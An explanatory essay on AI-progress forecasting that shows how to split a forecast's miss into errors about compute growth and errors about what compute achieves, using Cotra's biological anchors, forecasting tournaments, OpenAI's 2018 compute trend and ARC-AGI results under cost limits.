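A slowdown in compute growth would be the clearest test. If the logarithmic growth rate of a laboratory's training and experimental compute halved, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that horizon growth should also fall by about half, after a delay for training new models. If horizons kept doubling at the old rate for a year or two, AI labour or new ideas that need little compute would have to be making up for the missing compute.

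Without a slowdown, forecasters can watch whether the acceleration continues. On the AI Futures Project's account, the 1.7-fold effect should keep growing as Anthropic's models improve, even if compute grows no faster. Under the proportional model, if compute grows steadily, progress should return to its long-run rate once any temporary gain has run out. The benchmarks would have to include long, untidy research tasks, since Naam objects that progress on tidier ones doesn't carry over.

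Comparing companies would also help. If AI labour is the cause, a company with strong internal models should speed up more than one with the same compute growth but weaker AI assistants for its researchers. New methods that spread between companies would speed up both. Either comparison requires figures for experimental as well as training compute, which companies seldom publish.

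## Separating errors about compute from errors about what compute achieves

A forecaster who bases predictions on compute can misjudge how much compute laboratories will use or what that compute will achieve. If the forecaster wrote down an assumption about compute and a rule for turning compute into capability, a grader can work out how much each error contributed.

### Rerunning a forecast with the actual compute

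The procedure has four steps:

1. Recover the amount of compute that the forecaster assumed.
2. Find out how much developers actually used.
3. Put that figure into the forecaster's own model and change nothing else.
4. Split the miss. The difference between the original forecast and the rerun is the error about compute, and the difference between the rerun and the outcome is the error about everything else.

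To illustrate with invented growth rates, suppose a forecaster's rule is that capability equals 0.168 times the natural logarithm of effective compute, a slope that comes from Meta's families of models. She expects training compute to grow fourfold a year for two years, and better methods to make it three times as effective each year. Her forecast gain is

$$0.168 \times 2 \times \ln(4 \times 3) = 0.835$$

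Compute in fact grows fivefold a year, and capability rises by 1.0.

| | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth from methods | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 4-fold | 3-fold | 0.835 |
| Rerun | 5-fold | 3-fold | 0.910 |
| Outcome | 5-fold | unknown | 1.000 |

Compute accounts for 0.075 of the total miss of 0.165, and everything else accounts for the other 0.090. The split can't show what caused the 0.090. Methods may have improved 3.9-fold a year instead of threefold, or the true slope may have been 0.185 instead of 0.168. If the slope was wrong, the split also depends slightly on the order of the corrections, because correcting the slope first raises compute's part from 0.075 to 0.082.

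A forecast can also look right because its errors cancel. If capability had risen by exactly 0.835, the rerun would still give 0.910. The forecaster would then have underestimated compute and overestimated what compute achieves by the same amount.

The method needs accurate compute figures. If the estimate of total compute growth over the two years is off by a factor of three, the part of the miss attributed to compute changes by 0.185, which is more than the whole miss. The method therefore works best on forecasts that cover many years or miss by a wide margin.

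### OpenAI's 2018 trend and what followed

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Training AlphaGo Zero had taken 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, because start-ups were designing cheaper AI chips, researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once, and companies could afford much larger fleets. It gave no probability but warned against being confident that the trend would soon stop. Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further, telling a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology (quoted in Carey, *Interpreting AI compute trends*, 2018).

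OpenAI's trend, extended from AlphaGo Zero, reaches about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by mid-2023. The largest run that Epoch AI lists by then is GPT-4's, at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly 9,000 times less. Under the 0.168 rule, that shortfall corresponds to about 1.5 units of capability, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A forecaster who relied on the trend would therefore have badly overestimated progress, even with a perfect understanding of what compute achieves.

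The slowdown had begun by the time OpenAI published. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the largest training run doubled in size about ten times between 2015 and 2018 and less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2–1.5 billion.

Lyzhov's comparison depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero. Carey, following OpenAI, puts it at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is about half of GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI's figure is 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about 250 times lower. The two counts may differ in whether they include the games that the program played against itself to produce its training data. On Epoch AI's figures AlphaGo Zero never held the record, but the slowdown still appears:

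| Models compared | Period | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to GNMT (Google's translation system) | 2012–2016 | 11-fold |
| GNMT to GPT-3 | 2016–2020 | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 2020–2025 | 4.2-fold |

Growth picked up again with large language models but did not return to OpenAI's rate. Epoch AI's fivefold rate for the years since 2020 is slightly higher than the rate in the last row because Epoch AI tracks the top five models instead of comparing two.

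Carey had asked in July 2018 how long anyone could afford the earlier pace, at which compute per experiment grew tenfold a year. The price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so by Carey's calculation the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million. At that growth rate, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, within 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, within five to six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

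This was an upper limit, and Carey noted that the trend might end sooner, as it did. Growth slowed from tenfold but stayed fast. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth in spending on large training runs at 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate $10 million would become $200 billion in about 11 years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could afford the training compute for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the economy. She estimated the compute needed from biological comparisons, such as the amount of computation in a human brain. She then projected how quickly higher spending, cheaper chips and better methods would make that amount affordable. Her median date was 2050.

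*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in February 2026, compares Cotra's predicted growth rates with later data. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's estimates. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with methods contributing a factor of 1.3 and physical compute a factor of about 2.8.

| | Cotra's yearly growth | Later estimate | Share of the error (logarithmic scale) |
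|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 24% |
| Better methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 76% |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 100% |

Cotra came close on both spending and chip prices, but she left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Including it would have raised her forecast of annual compute growth from 2.8-fold to about 3.9-fold, so the omission is enough to explain the whole compute error. Forecasters could now make the opposite error by assuming that runs will keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on current trends frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. Compute growth may then slow unless developers add chips faster.

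Cotra based her estimate of progress in methods mainly on Hernandez and Brown's figure of 1.7-fold a year, but she assumed slower progress because she reasoned that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a system nobody has built. Without that adjustment, her error about methods would have been about 30% smaller on a logarithmic scale. She had written that she spent less time on the methods estimate than on any other main part of the model.

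The 76% is uncertain because nobody can observe the contribution of methods directly. If methods improved only 1.6-fold a year, as in the NanoGPT contest, compute accounts for more than half of Cotra's error. If they improved tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, compute accounts for about a ninth. The split also depends on how fast physical compute grew. If it grew fivefold and methods improved threefold, compute accounts for about two-fifths.

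Crox also reran the extended version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 and got a date of about 2030. The corrected growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a new estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate, although Alexander attributes the 2030 date to the growth rates. He considers the result encouraging because 2030 is close to what many people now expect. But transformative AI has not arrived, so the result only shows that the corrected forecast agrees with other forecasts.

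### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts to predict developments related to catastrophic risks. Three questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, set the answers side by side:

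| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> in 2024 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the compute needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters' questions differed from Cotra's. For example, the superforecasters used retail prices to predict chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters' last answer was about image classifiers, while Cotra's was about transformative AI.

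Whether Cotra or the superforecasters forecast price more accurately depends on the measure used. Hadshar found that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar had already passed both forecasts, so Cotra's higher figure was closer. The superforecasters were closer if we use rental prices. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and 400 trillion FLOP per second, a dollar buys between 4.8 and 9.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The superforecasters' figure falls within that range, and Cotra's is four to eight times too high.

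Cotra clearly forecast spending better than the superforecasters did. The largest run that Epoch AI lists before the end of 2024 is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At the same rental prices it would have cost $52–104 million, so the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was 1.5 to 3 times too low. Grok 4, from July 2025, would have cost $0.5–1 billion, close to Cotra's forecast. In 2022 Cotra became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, so her original forecast was better than her revision.

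The superforecasters were much further off on growth. Their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the cost of the largest run would rise about 9% a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 2.4-fold a year. On that path, the largest run of 2025 would have cost $38 million. The estimate for Grok 4 is 14 to 27 times as high.

In a companion post, Hadshar quotes some of the forecasters' reasons. One team observed that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Another cited Carey's analysis and pointed out that the 2018 trend would soon require more money than the largest companies had. That was a good reason to expect less than tenfold growth, but not to expect only 9%. A third team thought a shortage of text would hold models back and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 36 times as much training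 compute as Chinchilla.

The tournament's participants also underestimated what AI would achieve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI performance, and experts 24.6%. One outcome was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

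The participants didn't supply a rule linking compute to test scores, so a grader can't rerun their forecasts to calculate how much of the second error came from the first. The 0.168 rule allows a rough estimate. If the participants were right about prices, their threefold underestimate of spending in 2024 corresponds to 0.18 units, or about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, and their twentyfold underestimate in 2025 corresponds to about 11 months. Misjudged spending may therefore explain little of the error on the 2024 benchmarks and more of the error on the Olympiad. However, the rule covers only training compute, and the Olympiad systems also used a lot of inference compute.

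Putting forecasters' inputs into someone else's model can badly misrepresent their views. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they expected slower growth in spending. With those inputs, the model gave a 35% chance by 2070, but the superforecasters' median answer when asked directly was 3.75%. They evidently did not share Cotra's view of how much compute would be enough, or of what would happen once developers had it.

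### Metaculus: too much compute, too little progress

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, with separate questions about compute and benchmarks. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Each forecast assigned probabilities to a range of possible values, and Prieto recorded the percentile at which the true value fell. If forecasters are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

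The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions together, so a single overall grade would have hidden them.

Taken at face value, the results imply that forecasters misjudged what compute achieves by more than their benchmark scores alone suggest. In the invented example, if compute had grown only threefold a year and capability had still risen by 1.0, the rerun would give 0.738, below the original forecast of 0.835. Compute would then account for −0.097 of the miss and everything else for +0.262.

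However, the tournament's compute questions covered quantities such as the best GPU performance per dollar and the combined speed of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. They didn't measure the compute behind the benchmark results. Prieto points out that the TOP500 machines mostly run numerical simulations and that some of the fastest have no GPUs. Forecasters could therefore have overestimated the TOP500's combined speed while underestimating the compute AI laboratories would use. To separate the errors, Metaculus would have had to ask how much compute went into each record-setting model.

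### Objections to adjusting after the fact

A critic might say that such adjustments can excuse any failed forecast. A model like Cotra's has several inputs, and a sympathetic grader can often find one that, if corrected, would make the conclusion hold up. Alexander writes that correcting only her rate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close. But forecasters don't choose their inputs independently. If Cotra had expected faster algorithmic progress, she might also have raised her estimate of the compute required, because the date would otherwise have seemed implausibly early.

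This danger is a reason to correct only compute, to take the actual figure from someone with no stake in the result, and to treat successful forecasts the same way as failures. Used this way, the procedure can make a forecaster look worse, as it did for Brundage's Atari predictions. It also leaves most of Cotra's error in place on Crox's figures, because it doesn't correct her mistake about methods.

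Another objection is that spending responds to progress. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It also reports Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Investors and customers probably would not have paid for this if the models had stopped improving. In the invented example, unexpectedly good methods might have attracted the money that raised compute growth from fourfold to fivefold. The error about methods would then have caused the 0.075 attributed to compute.

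The objection is correct about causes, and the procedure doesn't resolve it. The split shows what the forecaster's model would have predicted with the correct amount of compute, but not why laboratories had that much. This matters more for longer forecasts. Very large data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so next year's total supply depends largely on decisions companies have already made, although a company can still move chips from serving customers to training. Over five or ten years, spending has plenty of time to respond to progress.

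Finally, predicting spending was part of the forecaster's job, so the original grade should stand, with errors about compute and errors about what compute achieves reported separately beside it. Separating them helps readers decide which parts of a forecaster's work to trust next. Cotra's record supports relying on her 2020 spending projections more than on her assumed rate of progress in methods. The superforecasters' record is a reason to distrust their forecasts of training costs for 2030 and 2050, whatever their overall accuracy.

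## Writing forecast questions that state a compute limit

A forecaster can avoid many disputes about spending by stating in the question how much compute a system may use. A test of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024 showed how much such a limit can matter. The test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had offered $600,000 to the first team to score 85%.

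ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles at two budgets:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

If the score rose evenly with the logarithm of cost, o3 would have reached 85% at about $1,500 per puzzle. A forecast that AI would reach 85% by the end of 2024 was therefore correct if it set no spending limit, but wrong if its limit was much below $1,500 per puzzle.

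Neither of OpenAI's runs could win the prize. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains that prize entries had to run offline on one P100 GPU in under 12 hours, which is about $10 of compute for all 100 puzzles, and that teams had to publish their code. OpenAI's cheaper run took first place on a separate leaderboard, which carried no prize and had a limit of $10,000 per entry (ARC Prize, *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*). The other run cost $456,000, which was over that limit.

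A month earlier, the compute limit had made little difference to the best scores. The public leaderboard allowed about 1,000 times as much compute as the contest, but its best entry scored 53.6%, compared with 55.5% for the contest's best.

AI systems have since passed 85% under tight limits too. In the offline contest on ARC-AGI-2, which is harder than ARC-AGI-1, the best score in 2025 was 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and that the best scored 91.25%. Those results came out in December, about six months after Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on other ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without the contest's hardware limit. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions.

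### No limit, or a fixed one

A forecaster could have asked the sample questions below during 2024, and o3's results settle most of them.

> Will any AI system score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024?

A forecast question with no compute limit measures what someone will achieve at whatever price they are willing to pay. Falling prices affect the answer only by letting more developers afford a large attempt. A rich developer can also make the answer "yes" by spending more on an existing method. Chollet and colleagues estimated that one such method, in which a language model writes and debugs short programs, could solve 85% of a benchmark's puzzles by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars. If nobody pays for such a run, the answer is "no" even though the method was good enough.

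> Will any AI system do this for at most $100 per puzzle, at list prices on the day of the test?

The answer is no, because o3 scored 75.7% within that limit. The limit is an amount of money, so a given score gets easier to reach as prices fall. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 84.7% for $0.17 per puzzle, while o3 had cost about 150 times as much for a lower score. Prices can also rise. Prieto thinks a spike in GPU prices, caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, probably explains the biggest misses on Metaculus's compute questions.

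The question has to fix the date of the prices because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. The estimated cost of the cheaper run changed twice:

| Estimate | Cost per puzzle | Cost of 100 puzzles | Within $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $20 | $2,012 | Yes |
| Using o1-pro's price, from March 2025 | $200 | $20,000 | No |
| Using o3-pro's price, from December 2025 | $26 | $2,680 | Yes |

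*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the original figures, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives the $200 estimate. OpenAI had done the same computation in all three cases.

The question should also state which calls to the model count. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that one system cost $38.99 per puzzle on one set and $19.69 on another. It suggests that failed calls, which the system had to repeat, caused most of the difference. Under a limit of $30 per puzzle, the system would qualify only on the second set.

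A limit in FLOP avoids these problems with prices, but outsiders often can't check it. They know o3's cheaper run used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, but not how many parameters the model used for each token. A limit on hardware and time, like the contest's 12 hours on one GPU, also caps the FLOP, and the organiser can enforce it by running the code.

Developers can get around any of these limits by moving compute to where the limit doesn't apply. For example, a limit on the cost of the test doesn't cover training, and OpenAI had trained the version of o3 it submitted on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. A developer could also cut its list price for the day of the test.

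Referring to someone else's limit in a forecast question is risky because the limit may change. ARC Prize's *day 1 update* said the contest's limits would rise over time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* the organization describes runs costing $18,817 and $26,098 as state of the art. A forecaster who wants a $10,000 limit should write it into the question.

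### Limits relative to an earlier system or to people

> Will any AI system score at least 70% on ARC-AGI-1 for no more per puzzle than the previous leader cost?

Jeremy Berman's system previously led the public leaderboard with 53.6%. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) puts its cost at about $29 per puzzle. o3 qualifies at $26 per puzzle and scored 22 points higher, so its lead didn't depend on the enormous run. At o1-pro's price, o3 would have cost seven times as much as Berman's system, and the answer to the question would be no.

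A question can measure improvement at equal running cost by limiting the new system to what an earlier system cost to run. If each system's cost is calculated at the prices of its own day, cheaper chips still count as improvement. Using the same day's prices for both systems removes most of that effect. The question writer can make a "yes" easy to reach by choosing a wasteful earlier system for comparison.

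> Will any AI system score at least 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for no more than a person would cost?

A question that limits the AI's spending to the cost of a person measures whether the AI can compete with people on price. The limit allows more computation every year if AI prices fall and wages don't. The answer can depend on how the grader calculates the cost of a person. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* estimates $0.30 to $0.60, based on one or two minutes at median wages. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses* mentions a system that scored 77.1% for about $2.56 per puzzle, which is within the $5 limit but over the $0.60 one.

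For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. It also calculated that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents per game if bought as electricity, about 19,000 times less than the payment per attempt. A question should therefore give the human cost in dollars, or state the wage and the time.

ARC-AGI-3 itself compares AI with people by counting moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level:

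$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that needs ten times as many moves as a person scores 1%. But the scoring formula doesn't count the computation between moves, so a developer can use any amount of it. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and a full test in that set-up cost $17,332.

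The software around the model also affects its score and cost. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, Astra's best score was 62.7%, for $26,098. With OpenAI's own tools for preserving the model's reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. None of the standard runs would qualify under a $20,000 limit, so a question that allowed any set-up would have a very different answer from one that required the standard set-up.

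### A pair of questions

> What will be the highest score on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024 by a system that costs at most $100 per puzzle? How much will the highest-scoring system cost per puzzle?

The answers are 75.7% and $4,560. A forecaster who had expected 60% and $50 would have underestimated both what a fixed budget could achieve and how much someone would spend. Asking two questions makes it possible to see each error separately, while a single question about reaching 85% would combine them.

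Falling prices raise the score a system can reach for $100. They also make the record-holding system cheaper to run, unless its developer spends the savings on more computation. A question about the record holder's cost is easy to distort, since a developer could spend a hundred times more for an extra tenth of a point. To prevent this, the question could ask for the cost of the cheapest system within one point of the record.

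### Scoring conditional forecasts

A forecaster can also make her probability depend on compute, for example by giving a 70% chance of a score above 85% if someone spends more than $1,000 per puzzle. Graders normally score such a forecast only if the condition occurs. She still does best by stating her honest probability, because if the condition doesn't occur, the forecast adds nothing to her score whatever number she gave.

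Many conditional forecasts never get a score, and forecasters who choose their own conditions can distort their records. For example, they can attach bold predictions to budgets that nobody is likely to spend, or give probabilities only for budgets where the answer seems obvious.

Asking for a probability at every level of compute reduces the loss. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether AI will pass three tests next year, depending on how much compute the best system uses compared with this year's leader. (The numbers are invented.)

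| Test | Under 3 times | 3 to 10 times | Over 10 times | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% | 50% | 80% | 15 times, passed | 0.04 |
| Coding | 30% | 50% | 70% | 5 times, passed | 0.25 |
| Puzzles | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2 times, failed | 0.01 |

If she had forecast only what would happen with more than ten times the compute, only her mathematics forecast would be scored, and her Brier score would be 0.04. Because she gave a probability for every compute level, all three tests count and her score is 0.10.

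Graders still score only one of the three probabilities for each test. The forecaster can also state how likely each level of compute is, which gives an overall probability that graders can always score. If she gives the three levels in the mathematics row probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, her overall probability of a pass is 0.3 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 80%, or 50%.

An evaluator can score forecasts for several inference compute limits by running the same model at each limit. ARC Prize tested o3 at both $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, so it could have scored forecasts for both amounts. Doing the same for training compute would mean training a model several times.

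Conditional forecasts can mislead officials who want to know what a larger budget would achieve. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to have a good method or a poor one. With heavy spending, a good method passes a test 90% of the time and a poor one 30%. The laboratory spends heavily on 80% of good methods and 20% of poor ones. Given heavy spending, the correct forecast of a pass is 78%, because heavy spending is a sign of a good method. If a government funded heavy spending in every case, 60% of methods would pass.

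### When the developer doesn't disclose compute

The cost of o3's larger run was not disclosed at first. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, pointed out that ARC Prize had given a price of $6,677 for the cheaper run on 400 public puzzles and said only that the larger run took about 172 times as much compute. Multiplying the price by 172 gives $1.15 million. But ARC Prize's token counts for those puzzles, 111 million for the cheaper run and 9.5 billion for the larger, differ by a factor of only 86, which gives about $570,000. A cost estimate from these figures could therefore be off by a factor of two.

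A question needs a rule for when a developer doesn't publish the compute behind a result. Voiding the question in such cases would exclude secretive developers, who often have the best results. Counting the result as a "no" makes the forecast depend partly on whether developers disclose their compute. If there is a 60% chance that a system will qualify and a 50% chance that its developer will then publish the compute, the correct forecast under this rule is 30%.

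The best rule for limits on inference compute is to count only runs that the test's organiser has carried out or checked. The rule also has to cover software settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. François Chollet, who created the test, accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all customers, as long as developers clearly report the settings and the cost.

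For training compute, the question can name an estimator, such as Epoch AI, and a date. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the estimate is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, with a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that the system stayed within the limit. The grader can weight the two possible outcomes by their probabilities instead of choosing one. If the system reached the required score, an 80% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.64, or 0.13.

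### How forecasting platforms ask about compute

Metaculus's 2019 tournament and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament each had separate questions about compute and performance, so neither shows how well forecasters expected AI to perform with a given amount of compute.

METR's 2025 survey asked whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Faster spending could make the answer "yes" without any acceleration in research.

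ARC Prize's 2026 contest is a real forecasting target with a compute limit. The *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered a $150,000 bonus for scoring 85% within the contest's hardware limits, but ARC Prize planned to announce those limits only at launch. Anyone forecasting the result before then also had to guess how much compute the teams would get. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to Faisal, so forecasters could ask about scores at several budgets before any results exist.
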